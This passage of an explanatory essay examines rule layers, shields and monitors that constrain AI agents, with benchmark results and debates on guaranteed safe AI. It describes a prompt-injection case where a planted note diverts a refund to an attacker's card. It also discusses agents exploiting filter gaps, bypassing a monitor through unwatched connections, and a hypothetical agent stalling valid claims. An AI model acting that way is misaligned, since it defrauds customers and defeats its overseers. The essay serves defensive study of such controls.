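Huang and Ontañón tested this in a simple strategy game where the agent directs workers to gather resources. During training, a mask limited which units the agent could select. With the mask, trained agents scored 40 on maps of every size. After the researchers removed the mask, the same agents scored 33.5 on the smallest map, then 25.9, 17.3 and 17.4 as the maps grew. On the largest map, they tried to select a unit that wasn't there about 150 times per game of at most 200 steps.

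The agents trained with a mask had still learned something useful. Agents trained with a penalty for invalid actions instead never averaged more than 1 on the three larger maps.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper drop for agents trained on Craftax, a game of exploring and crafting with 43 actions. One agent scored 45.6 with its mask and −0.9 without it. Its network represented situations where an action was valid much like those where it wasn't, because the mask had made it unnecessary to tell them apart.

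The researchers then trained the network both to play and to predict which actions were valid. When the agent used these predictions as its mask, it scored 43.2. The predictions were about 99% accurate, but a mask based on them no longer guarantees that the agent takes only valid actions. The agent also still needs a mask to stop it from taking invalid actions, even though it has learned which ones are valid.

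Letting an agent learn from failed attempts can also teach it to avoid an action even where the action would be useful. In Craftax, an agent can descend only when it is on a staircase, so early in training nearly all its attempts fail. For agents without a mask, the probability of descending fell even on staircases, from 2.3% to below 0.01%, and took over 100 million frames of play to start recovering. An office agent that is often blocked from emailing outsiders might similarly stop answering customers.

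Invalid actions in these games achieve nothing, so an agent has an incentive to stop trying them eventually. It lacks that incentive when a safety rule forbids an action that would earn a reward, as safety rules often do.

### Taking the shield away

Carr and colleagues, whose shields work when part of the state is hidden, also tried removing the shield after the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. The table gives the average number of violations across six tasks.

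| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |
| Kept | 0 | 0 |

Agents whose shield was suddenly removed broke the rules in about 47% of the remaining episodes, compared with 63% for agents that never had one. So they had learned only a little about avoiding violations from a thousand episodes without one.

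Fading the shield out worked far better. The researchers gradually lowered the probability of applying it from one to zero, so the agent occasionally took a forbidden action and saw the result. In these tasks, the result was usually a large penalty or the end of the episode, so the reward also discouraged what the rule forbade.

Fading the shield could have the opposite effect if breaking the rule earned more reward. A navigation device that saved twelve minutes by going the wrong way down a one-way street would learn that the shortcut works. The shield lets an agent gain experience before it faces the danger, but the agent still learns about the danger from the reward.

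### Keeping the filter on

The simplest answer is to keep the layer in place permanently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this doesn't have to make the agent perform worse. The paper's ideal filter changes an action only if that action could take the agent out of the winning region. The agent can train with this filter without any information about it. If the training method converges, the agent and filter together perform as well as the best safe policy.

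In tests with a simulated car, a filter that checked actions by simulating ahead allowed no violations, and the trained agents scored at least as well as unfiltered ones. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, let some violations through.

The theorem covers the agent and the filter together. The agent gets the reward for the corrected action, so it has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. The same is true of shields that credit the agent for corrected actions. *Safety Filtering While Training* warns that an agent may come to depend on its filter and perform poorly without it.

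The theorem also narrows the worry about workarounds to gaps in the filter. If the filter prevents every harmful outcome and no action can disable it, anything the agent learns to do under it is safe. Steering towards states where the filter allows more actions is then just good planning, as in a ko fight. But if the filter has gaps, the agent will tend to learn to exploit them when doing so increases its reward.

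Developers have to choose whether an agent should learn from being blocked. If it does, it might become safer, but it might also get better at getting around the rule. An agent that doesn't learn from being blocked won't try to defeat the rule layer, but it also won't have learned to be safe without it.

If developers penalize the agent for each blocked proposal, it can avoid the penalty by either giving up the forbidden action or disguising it, and the reward is the same for both. Without a penalty, developers can use the log of blocked proposals as evidence of what the agent would do if the layer failed. A penalty could remove that evidence without changing what the agent would do.

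## How well do rule layers work on language-model agents?

Rule layers for language-model agents reliably block the actions their rules forbid. In tests on customer-service tasks, agents with a rule layer complete about as many tasks as agents without one, and sometimes more. They complete far fewer when they have to act on information from documents that an attacker could have written. Rule layers also fail to prevent some harm, mostly from what agents write to people and from actions that no rule covers.

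### One exchange, from proposal to execution

Many of these systems work in three steps, which Bhattarai and Vu call propose, decide and execute. The language model proposes a *tool call*, a structured request such as "exchange this item and settle the difference with this card". A reference monitor, ordinary code with no language model in it, decides whether the written policy allows the call. If it does, a trusted adapter turns the request into a command and runs it. The model never sends commands to the protected tools itself.

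Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, give an example from an online shop. A customer wants to exchange an item. A note planted in one of the agent's tool results tells it to settle the price difference with an attacker's gift card, and adds that the customer has already approved. Without a guard, the agent makes the exchange and never asks the customer. With the researchers' rule layer, LEANGUARD, the exchange goes as follows:

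1. The agent proposes the exchange, naming the gift card.
2. LEANGUARD intercepts the call and looks up the facts in the shop's database, such as who owns the order and which cards are on the account. Text in tool results never counts as evidence, so the note's claim about approval has no effect.
3. LEANGUARD refuses the call because the customer hasn't confirmed it and the card isn't on the account. It sends the agent the names of the failed rules and a hint to ask the customer.
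4. The agent asks, and the customer confirms on a separate, trusted screen. The confirmation is valid for this exact exchange and only once.
5. The agent proposes the corrected exchange, and every rule passes. LEANGUARD records the call before running it, so the agent can't repeat the exchange while waiting to hear whether it worked.

A LEANGUARD policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions. For a call in context c, the decision is

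allow(c) = (some permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no check ends in an error).

The last condition covers missing information. Suppose a rule allows payments to any account that is not on a blocklist. If the blocklist fails to load, LEANGUARD refuses the payment, whereas a carelessly written program could treat the account as unlisted and let the payment through.

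### What the guarantee covers

Bhattarai and Vu state the guarantee as a theorem. Let A be a finite list of action types, and let σ(a, x, c) be a function that returns "allow" or "deny" for action a with details x in context c. Suppose σ is deterministic, involves no language model, and checks every action before it runs. Then no sequence of model outputs can cause the system to execute an action outside A or one that σ denies. They call this "an authorization guarantee, not a behavioral guarantee about the LLM". The model can still suggest unsafe actions, and the check does not control its aims.

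As with the proof for AlphaGo, the conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions, so the hard part is making the assumptions true. For LEANGUARD, Sankar and colleagues proved one of them, that the checker allows a call only if the policy's formal definition does. They wrote both the policy and the checker in Lean, the language AlphaProof uses for its proofs. Their proof assumes that the adapter reports the database correctly and that every consequential call goes through the checker. FORGE, the monitor that records what may have influenced each action, depends on the same two conditions. Palumbo and colleagues note that an agent's code could bypass FORGE by writing directly to a network connection it doesn't watch.

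The tools also have to do what their descriptions say. If a weather tool secretly uploads files, a monitor that approves a weather request also approves the upload. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) therefore vets tools before an agent may use them. Its test set paired eight ordinary tools with malicious copies that had the same descriptions. Logical rules that used the descriptions, records of each program's requests to the operating system, and trial runs rejected six of the eight malicious tools and none of the ordinary ones. With an added analysis of the source code, the rules rejected seven malicious tools but also two ordinary ones, because legitimate administrative tools have dangerous abilities too.

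ToolGuardian also checks calls against the current task and looks for risky combinations, such as reading private data and then using the network. It judged all 20 test scenarios correctly. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so they take the result as evidence that the program implements the rules, not that the rules would cover real use.

### Checking only the form of a call

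*Grammar-constrained decoding* is the technique most similar to AlphaZero's mask. A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to an output that fits a formal grammar, and masks all the others.

A grammar can ensure that every exchange request contains an order number, an item and a card number in the right format, but not that the card belongs to the customer, because the same card number is right for one account and wrong for another. A chess program with only this kind of mask could play illegal moves, as long as it wrote them in correct notation.

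Checking only the form of a call would have missed most of the 1,702 calls that LEANGUARD stopped in Sankar and colleagues' customer-service tests. Only 17 had badly formed arguments. Another 534 used tools the agent wasn't permitted to use, mostly functions on the customer's own phone, and a grammar listing only the agent's own tools would have excluded those as well. Nearly all the rest broke rules about the customer, the order or what had happened earlier.

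Masking tokens can also change which action a model takes. Suppose a model starts 90% of its replies with a refund call, but 99% of those replies later break the grammar. The other 10% are messages to the customer, which always fit the grammar. Redrawing whole replies until one fits would produce a refund 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1) = 8% of the time. Masking each token would produce a refund 90% of the time, because the mask makes the model complete every call it starts. Masking and redrawing give the same probabilities for single moves in Go, but not for outputs made of many tokens.

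A grammar should also let the model decline. One constraint in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* accepts either a well-formed tool call or a message to the user. If it accepted only tool calls, the model would have to call a tool even when it would otherwise refuse.

### Checking history and the origin of data

LEANGUARD can also check what happened before a call. Its rules can require that an event occurred earlier, that it was the last relevant event, or that a condition has held since that event. For example, a rule can let the agent change an order only if it has already looked up that particular order.

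Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a rule layer that keeps a store of facts. Only tool results and the user's messages can add to the store, so the agent can't satisfy a rule just by claiming something is true. Each approval covers only one attempt, so if a booking change fails, the agent needs a new approval to try again.

Containment depends a good deal on the source of the facts that the rules check. One check in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* compares the owner of an airline ticket with a user ID that the agent supplies in the call. This catches an agent that confuses two customers, but an agent trying to cancel someone else's ticket could pass the check by entering the owner's ID, if it knew it.

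FORGE checks where the data behind an action came from. Palumbo and colleagues write its rule against leaks as

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

The monitor denies any action that sends something outside the organisation and may depend on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Untrusted input is "tainted", and so is anything that depends on something tainted. This recursive definition lets the monitor follow an influence through any number of steps. Everything a model writes depends on all the messages it received, so one untrusted web page taints all the model's later output in that conversation.

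CaMeL, a 2025 system by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps untrusted text from influencing the plan by fixing the sequence of steps using only trusted instructions. It also tracks what the agent may do with each piece of data it then reads. According to Yu and colleagues, CaMeL reduced successful attacks to zero for some models. In its main configuration, agents completed 77% of tasks with it and 84% without. Across six model configurations, the completion rate fell by 3 to 32 percentage points.

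### Results on customer-service tasks

Several groups tested their rule layers on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Each company has a written policy, and the benchmark mainly checks whether the company's records are correct at the end of each conversation.

| Rule layer | Tasks and agents | Rule-breaking, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with |
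|---|---|---|---|
| LEANGUARD with feedback | All three companies, five Qwen models | At least 33 calls → 0 | 72.7% → 70.9% |
| NOMOS | Airline, Gemma 4 26B | 66.3% of changes → 2.6% | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| NOMOS | Shop, Gemma 4 26B | 30.8% of changes → 6.9% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| FORGE | Airline, three frontier models | Not measured | 74.7% → 81.5% |
| FORGE | Shop, three frontier models | Not measured | 86.3% → 87.4% |
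| *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* | Airline, GPT-5 | 20% of tasks → 0 | 68% → 70% |

The zeros in the third column follow from the method, since these studies counted violations with the same rules they enforced. Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of rules they wrote by hand, so their figures are better evidence of how well the policy was enforced.

Sankar and colleagues ran 278 tasks with each of five Qwen models, which ranged from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without LEANGUARD, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether the simulated customers had consented. When LEANGUARD explained its refusals, the change in task success could be due to chance (p = 0.21). When it reported only that a call had not run, success fell to 68.9%, a drop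 unlikely to be due to chance.

The results behind the average differed by company. With explanations, success rose by about 2.5 points for the airline and the phone company but fell by 7.9 points for the shop. A shop owner might hesitate to accept that drop to prevent violations in a few percent of runs, depending on whether a violation means a wrong address or a stolen refund.

After a refusal, agents often proposed the same call again. Explaining the refusals reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. It also raised the share of refused actions that the agent later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. That share is low partly because some of the refused actions were forbidden outright or had already been done.

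Sankar and colleagues also wrote a program that looks for a permitted version of a refused call. It found one for 88 of 252 refusals caused by a wrong detail and proved that the policy allowed it, typically in 2 milliseconds. In 64 of those 88 cases, the correction was to send a refund to the original payment method. They ran the program on records of finished conversations, so no agent has yet used its suggestions.

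Restricting an agent can help it complete tasks. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* suggests that a refusal with a reason lets the agent correct itself before it finishes with a wrong result. Success rose by 31.1 points on the 33 combinations of airline task and model where FORGE blocked something, which fits this explanation. The scoring also contributes. A forbidden cancellation leaves the airline's records wrong, which the benchmark counts as a failure, so blocking it gives the agent another chance. A rule layer would lower the score if breaking the rules helped to finish the task.

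NOMOS's airline result also reflects less activity. With the rule layer, the agent made 116 changes to the records instead of 353, but it completed more tasks. The share of runs that succeeded without breaking any rule Yu and colleagues checked rose from 32.4% to 47.6%.

Speed is not a serious obstacle. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE typically took less than a millisecond to decide on a call, according to Palumbo and colleagues.

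### Results against planted instructions

Rule layers reduce task success more when an attacker has hidden instructions in what the agent reads. Bhattarai and Vu propose that a gate should reduce task success by less than 10%. Rule layers meet that target in most of the customer-service tests, but in several of the tests with attackers the reduction is much larger.

Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD on DTap, a collection of simulated workplaces for testing attacks on agents. Attacks that addressed the agent directly succeeded 57.9% of the time without LEANGUARD and 5.9% with it. For attacks hidden in material the agent read, the success rate fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the share of harmless tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

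The main reason is that the agents had permission to read records but not to change them, so they could not make bookings, place trades or send emails, no matter who asked. In the phone company's tasks, which rarely require changes, agents completed 75% of harmless tasks with or without LEANGUARD, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The researchers acknowledge that a policy that allowed legitimate changes would protect less than these figures suggest.

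In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, LEANGUARD had allowed no tool call that changed anything. The harm was in the agents' replies, which included misstated bills, invented company policies and manipulated diagnoses. A monitor for tool calls doesn't check what the agent tells people, so it misses much of the harm that could be done by an agent whose main job is to talk to customers or patients.

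How a policy is written can matter as much as the monitor that enforces it. Palumbo and colleagues ran two policies through FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel and office tasks. One policy blocks consequential actions once the agent has read anything untrusted. The other checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. In both cases and in the comparison without FORGE, the software also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

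| Policy | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Blocks after any untrusted input | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Checks the request and the target | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The two policies stopped almost the same share of attacks, but agents completed nearly twice as many harmless tasks under the policy that examined each action. Even with that policy, they completed far fewer than without FORGE. Legitimate tasks often require an agent to act on what it has read, such as sending a payment to the account number on a bill, and an attack can look identical.

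Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS on the banking tasks with Progent, which has a language model write a new policy for each user request. Attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without protection, 5.6% with Progent and never with NOMOS. Most of Progent's failures came from two requests to pay a bill, one of which was "pay the bill, like last month". Neither request names the recipient, so a policy based only on the request can't specify who should be paid.

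NOMOS had a standing rule that let the agent pay only recipients whom the user had named or paid before. The rule blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked the legitimate payment of a new supplier's bill. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent diverted money to someone the user had paid before, which the rule allowed.

On the workplace chat tasks, correcting a single faulty NOMOS rule reduced successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none. It also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

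### How much of a policy can become rules?

These results depend on someone having turned the policy into rules that a program can check. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* estimates that ordinary code could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 requirements it examines for three agents: 17 of 18 for an in-car voice assistant, 42 of 51 for τ²-bench's customer-service agent and 34 of 57 for a medical-records assistant.

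Most of the 93 rules are simple. Checks on a call's details, fixed formats, fixed replies and confirmation screens cover 88 of them. The other five need a record of earlier events or of where information came from.

The remaining quarter includes requirements about tone, not making things up, the order of questions, and matters of judgement. One example is "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it." The paper suggests replacing this with a weaker but more precise rule that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce that rule, but a customer who writes "I'd like my money back" would get no compensation.

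The 74% probably overstates what a typical organisation could achieve. The study began with 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, but only seven of them stated their requirements precisely enough to check. The customer-service and car policies come from that small group, and a language model wrote most of the medical one. But the researchers considered only six enforcement methods, so others might cover more. Baracaldo adds that machines can't yet enforce laws such as the EU's data-protection regulation directly, so somebody first has to break them down into specific requirements.

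### Errors in turning prose into rules

Writing rules by hand is slow, so several groups have a language model draft them. Yu and colleagues studied what goes wrong when software enforces those drafts exactly as written. A model read each sentence of the airline's and the shop's policies five times and proposed rules, using a fixed list of conditions. Structural defects appeared in 29 of the 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of the 53 proposed shop rules.

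In one case, the policy required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two for identifying customers, until the agent had identified the customer, so no conversation could have succeeded. Other draft rules required the customer's approval just to look up a flight, or checked a detail that the tool doesn't take as input.

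A stronger model made some of the same mistakes. One of its rules required a login that the airline's system doesn't offer, and would have blocked all 14 of the agent's tools.

A program can find these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs, without a language model or a theorem prover. NOMOS repaired or rejected the faulty drafts, merged duplicates and dropped rules that appeared in only one or two of the five readings. This left 10 rules for the airline and 5 for the shop.

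NOMOS checks the rules one at a time, so it can pass two rules that block each other because each forbids the tool that would satisfy the other. Kim and colleagues' check for robot shields avoids this problem by establishing that there is always an action that satisfies all the rules together.

A rule can also be well formed and mean the opposite of the policy. The phone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model's rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when they are appropriate. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over recorded conversations with an unguarded agent. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that ended well.

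### Finding the rules that are missing

Replaying old conversations reveals rules that block too much, but it doesn't reveal missing rules, because they block nothing. Of the 40 forbidden changes that NOMOS let through in the shop, 21 broke one of two requirements that had no rule. One limits where the agent may send a refund, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself.

Yu and colleagues counted violations with hand-written rules that initially lacked the same two requirements. They found the gap through an audit with a second language model. After they added the missing rules, the measured rate of violations with NOMOS rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour had not changed. Any figure for how well a rule layer enforces a policy therefore depends on how completely the rules used to count violations cover that policy.

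Palumbo and colleagues check translated policies for coverage, meaning that each requirement in the text has at least one rule, and for faithfulness, meaning that each rule has a basis in the text. A coverage check could have flagged both of the shop's missing requirements. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that neither check guarantees a correct translation.

Mutation testing, an established software engineering technique, could help assess the tests themselves. An engineer deliberately damages the rules, for example by deleting the limit on refunds, and reruns the tests. If they all still pass, they can't detect that the limit is missing. Yu and colleagues' original violation counter would have failed this check.

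People can also read the rules. LEANGUARD's policies for all three companies contain 45 rules in 583 lines, and each NOMOS rule includes the sentence it came from. A manager can compare the rule with that sentence, which nobody can do with a network's weights. But reading the main rule may not be enough. FORGE's one-line rule against leaks works only if somebody has labelled the right files as sensitive.

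Some errors come from ambiguity in the written policy. The airline requires customers to confirm a change before the agent makes it. If an agent lists three changes and the customer replies "yes", that could count as approval for all three or only for the first. Under the stricter reading, which Yu and colleagues chose, 66.3% of the unguarded agent's changes broke the rules, compared with 36.8% under the other reading. The airline has to decide which reading it meant before a program can enforce the policy.

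## Could such a layer contain a general agent?

A rule layer can contain an agent that works through a short list of commands with known effects, but nobody has shown how to contain a general agent, meaning one that can attempt almost any task a person could do with a computer. Some researchers think it is possible, either by building safety rules into the agent's planner or by requiring a proof that its actions are safe. Critics reply that much of the harm a general agent could do would come from how it influences people, and that nobody can model people well enough to prove anything useful about them.

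### LeCun's guardrail objectives

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) that he wants AI to be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He said the same in a 2025 talk in Paris, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. Fine-tuning here means further training on examples of good answers. LeCun objects to this method in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), because people can ask an endless variety of questions and the examples can never cover them all.

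His alternative is a planner that predicts what its actions will lead to. It works in four steps:

1. A perception module turns sensor readings into a description of the current state.
2. The planner imagines a sequence of actions, and a learned world model predicts the state after each one.
3. The planner adds up a task cost, which measures how far the final state is from the goal, and guardrail costs for every state along the way.
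4. It searches for the sequence with the lowest total. LeCun lists Monte Carlo tree search among the possible methods.

If ŝ₁ to ŝₙ are the predicted states, T is the task cost and G is the guardrail cost, the planner minimizes

T(ŝₙ) + G(ŝ₁) + G(ŝ₂) + … + G(ŝₙ).

LeCun describes the guardrails as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", but an immutable term can still be a soft constraint, like the navigation device's penalty for a wrong-way route. If a hospital robot's guardrail adds a penalty of 100 for passing too close to a person, the robot will still do so whenever that reduces its task penalties by more than 100.

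A designer could make the guardrail hard by giving an infinite cost to passing too close to a person. The robot would then never choose a plan that it *predicts* will do so. But this guardrail checks a neural network's predictions, so unlike AlphaGo's list of legal moves, it doesn't hold for every setting of the network's weights. With random weights in its world model, the robot could drive into a patient while predicting an empty corridor.

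LeCun also wants the world model to drop details that it can't predict, and to drop more of them when it plans further ahead. This makes long plans possible, but a guardrail can only score what the model keeps, so it can't account for a wet patch on the floor that the model has discarded.

Rules about people add another learned component. A critique titled *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes LeCun's suggestion that designers could hard-wire a drive that responds to joy in nearby humans. A programmer can set how much joy counts, but a network has to learn to recognize it. The planner searches for the lowest cost, and anything the network mistakes for joy would lower the cost as much as real joy.

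LeCun has partial answers. His planner can consider a range of plausible predictions and choose the plan with the best worst case, which works if the range includes what happens. He also expects future systems to estimate how reliable their predictions are. And a guardrail can rule out a result whichever actions would lead to it, which a list of legal moves can't do.

In 2025 he compared the task to making aircraft safe through careful engineering and regulation, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. That is a reasonable hope for robots, but engineers would have to test each system to show that it is that reliable.

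LeCun now has the money to try, as his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said in the lecture that almost no current agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that this might make them dangerous. AMI Labs says its world models will let agents plan "subject to safety guardrails", and its intended uses include industrial control, robotics and healthcare.

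### Guaranteed safe AI

A second group wants a proof where LeCun has a prediction. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which they would produce from three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically what would happen as a result of the AI's output.
- A *safety specification* defines which of those effects are acceptable.
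- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The shield for the water tank had all three: its flow rates, its rules about the water level and the solution of its safety game. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to far more capable systems. It doesn't require anyone to understand the AI's network, because the verifier can check the AI's outputs.

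A verifier without a world model can check only how outputs relate to inputs. That is enough to apply the rules of Go or a limit on refunds, but not a rule about outcomes, such as "this action will not injure anyone".

A proof about outcomes is only as reliable as the model it uses. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 1,000, the guaranteed probability of safety for a 1,000-step plan is only 37%. Raising it to 99% would require an ε of about one in 100,000, and someone would have to establish that figure for situations no one has seen before.

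For human behaviour, they suggest that the world model list the things each person might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier would then have to show that the plan is safe for all of them. A self-driving car doesn't need to predict where a pedestrian will walk if its plan is safe for every place the pedestrian could reach in the next two seconds.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building the checks into dangerous equipment. Computer chips would run only programs that carry a proof of safety, and DNA synthesizers, drones and laboratories would not operate without one. AI would be allowed to write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker. The checker can be small, since one for the proof language Metamath takes only 300 lines of code. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove something false or do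 what is provably impossible.

Building limits into machines has an advantage over putting a layer around one agent. A synthesizer that can't make smallpox can't make it for any person or agent, including agents whose owners have removed all other safeguards. But these limits protect only against dangers that someone has foreseen and designed a machine to prevent.

### The programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple set up and directed. The original plan included a "gatekeeper" AI that would help build safe products for areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page describes an £18 million award for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning.

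In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme would now broaden its mathematical tools instead of investing in specialised AI systems to use them. The new aim, set out in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, is an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to quickly produce many formally verified products. According to ARIA's programme page, cybersecurity is the main application and Dalrymple has become a technical advisor.

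The change suggests that writing proofs is no longer the main obstacle, because general-purpose AI can do more and more of it. The main obstacles left are the world model and the specification. Both are comparatively easy in cybersecurity, so it is a sensible place to start. A program's behaviour follows from its code, and Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is easy to specify that nobody may log in without valid credentials. Success in cybersecurity would make the software around an agent, including the rule layer, much harder to break, but it wouldn't define what a general agent may say to people.

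### The argument that nobody can model enough of the world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that their guarantees fail when extended to the physical world. Engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proof covered errors in the code and did not guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk in place.

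He then considers what it would take to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus may take years to show its effects. Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* likewise says that such a proof would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

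A reader of Dickson's article objects in a comment that he has picked an unnecessarily hard version of the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose synthesizers that can't make *certain* pathogens, which requires a list of sequences but no simulated bodies. This reply works for known pathogens, but a new one designed by a capable AI wouldn't be on the list.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised an older objection, that a proof about the physical world could become invalid when physicists revise their theories. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes him to support its argument that no one could prove a real general AI safe. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer, which is that current physics is extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and the specification can require the system to stay within them.

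Nora Ammann, who worked on the original proposal, answers Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model needs to be correct but not exact. If it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and that prediction is correct, a proof can rely on it without the exact temperature. She would also have a monitor compare the model's predictions with events and hand control to a simpler, trusted system when they diverge. The proof then needs to cover only a short period, after which the backup can still bring everything to a safe state.

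This is convincing for machines that have a safe state to return to. A car can brake, and a cooling plant can go back to its ordinary controller. But if an agent has talked someone into emptying a savings account, switching to a more cautious agent won't undo it.

Conversation is also a problem for models that are correct but inexact. One reader of Ammann's reply asked how anyone could produce such a model of human psychology. If the model allows for every way a person might react to a message, the verifier would reject nearly everything the agent could say, because someone might react to almost any sentence by doing something harmful. If the designer narrows the model to normal reactions, it may leave out how a person reacts when a very persuasive agent sets out to manipulate them. I know of no proposal that solves this problem for speech. Another reader called the idea that useful models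 of this kind are feasible "risible", which is too sweeping, since the models of pedestrians and cooling plants are useful.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against a chatbot giving harmful advice would be hard to specify. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dickson adds that even a true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead when taken out of context, and that the designer can't know where a chatbot's answer will end up. A rule layer could ban specific statements, but nobody can list all the harmful ones.

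### The nearest action that no rule blocks

Even a long list of forbidden actions may only redirect an agent whose goals are wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. An agent with a harmful goal ranks its options by how well they achieve it. If a rule blocks the best option, the agent takes the next best, which is often a slight variation that does much the same harm.

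Suppose a shop's refund agent has learned to keep payouts as low as possible, and a customer has a valid claim. The option the agent ranks highest is to reject it. If the shop forbids that, the agent asks for another photo of the damage, then another, until the customer gives up. If the shop allows only one photo request, the agent refers the claim to a department with a three-month backlog. To get the claim paid, the shop has to block every option the agent ranks above paying, and the better the agent is at finding options, the more the shop has to block.

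Advocates of proof accept much of this. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable stand-in for harm may match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once a strong planner optimizes against the measure. They want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, there is some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI may find. They conclude that patching is hopeless and that safety requires proof.

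That argument is valid for a finite system with a complete mathematical description, but some violations could take too long for any computer to find. A proof also rules out workarounds only for the property that someone specified. For example, the shop could prove that its agent never rejects a valid claim, but the agent could still keep asking the customer for more photos instead of approving it.

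### Three agents

One reply to all these objections is to give agents narrower jobs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that designers can often define safety for a specific task, while a general assistant needs a broad definition of harm. They describe an agent that only proves theorems and adds them to a library, and never takes an action that meaningfully affects the outside world.

Three agents show how the containment argument weakens as the job gets broader. The first is a Go program like AlphaGo. The second is a refund agent with twelve typed commands, each of which accepts only certain kinds of value, such as an order number or an amount of money. It can look up an order, a customer or a delivery, request a photo, offer a choice between refund and exchange, refund all or part of the price, order an exchange, issue a return label, send one of ten standard replies, refer the case to staff,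 or close it. The third may run any code and talk to anyone.

| | Go program | Refund agent | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It affects the world only through its actions | Yes | Yes, if it has no other access to the shop's systems | Yes, but its actions include programs it leaves running and people it persuades |
| Only permitted actions take effect | Yes | Yes, if the checks are correct and use accurate records | Only if no code it runs can alter or get around the rule layer |
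| Every permitted action is tolerable | Yes | Yes, with well-chosen limits | No |
| Worst permitted result | A lost game | A limited sum of money and some unpaid claims | Unknown |

An agent can have a huge number of options and still be safe. The Go program can play far more games than anyone could inspect, but the worst it can do is lose a game.

The shop can calculate the worst result the refund agent could cause. Suppose the rules allow one refund per order, never more than the price and always to the original payment method, up to a total of £10,000 a day. If the shop reviews the accounts weekly, a malicious agent could give away £70,000 before anyone noticed. It could also pay nobody, and with 200 valid claims a day averaging £40, customers would be short by £56,000 after a week.

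The spending limit does nothing about unpaid claims, but the shop can remove the agent's power to close an unpaid case and have the software pass every such case to staff after two days. A hostile agent could still waste the staff's time and delay payments, but that is tolerable. The shop can find this remedy because it has only twelve commands to check, first one at a time and then in combination.

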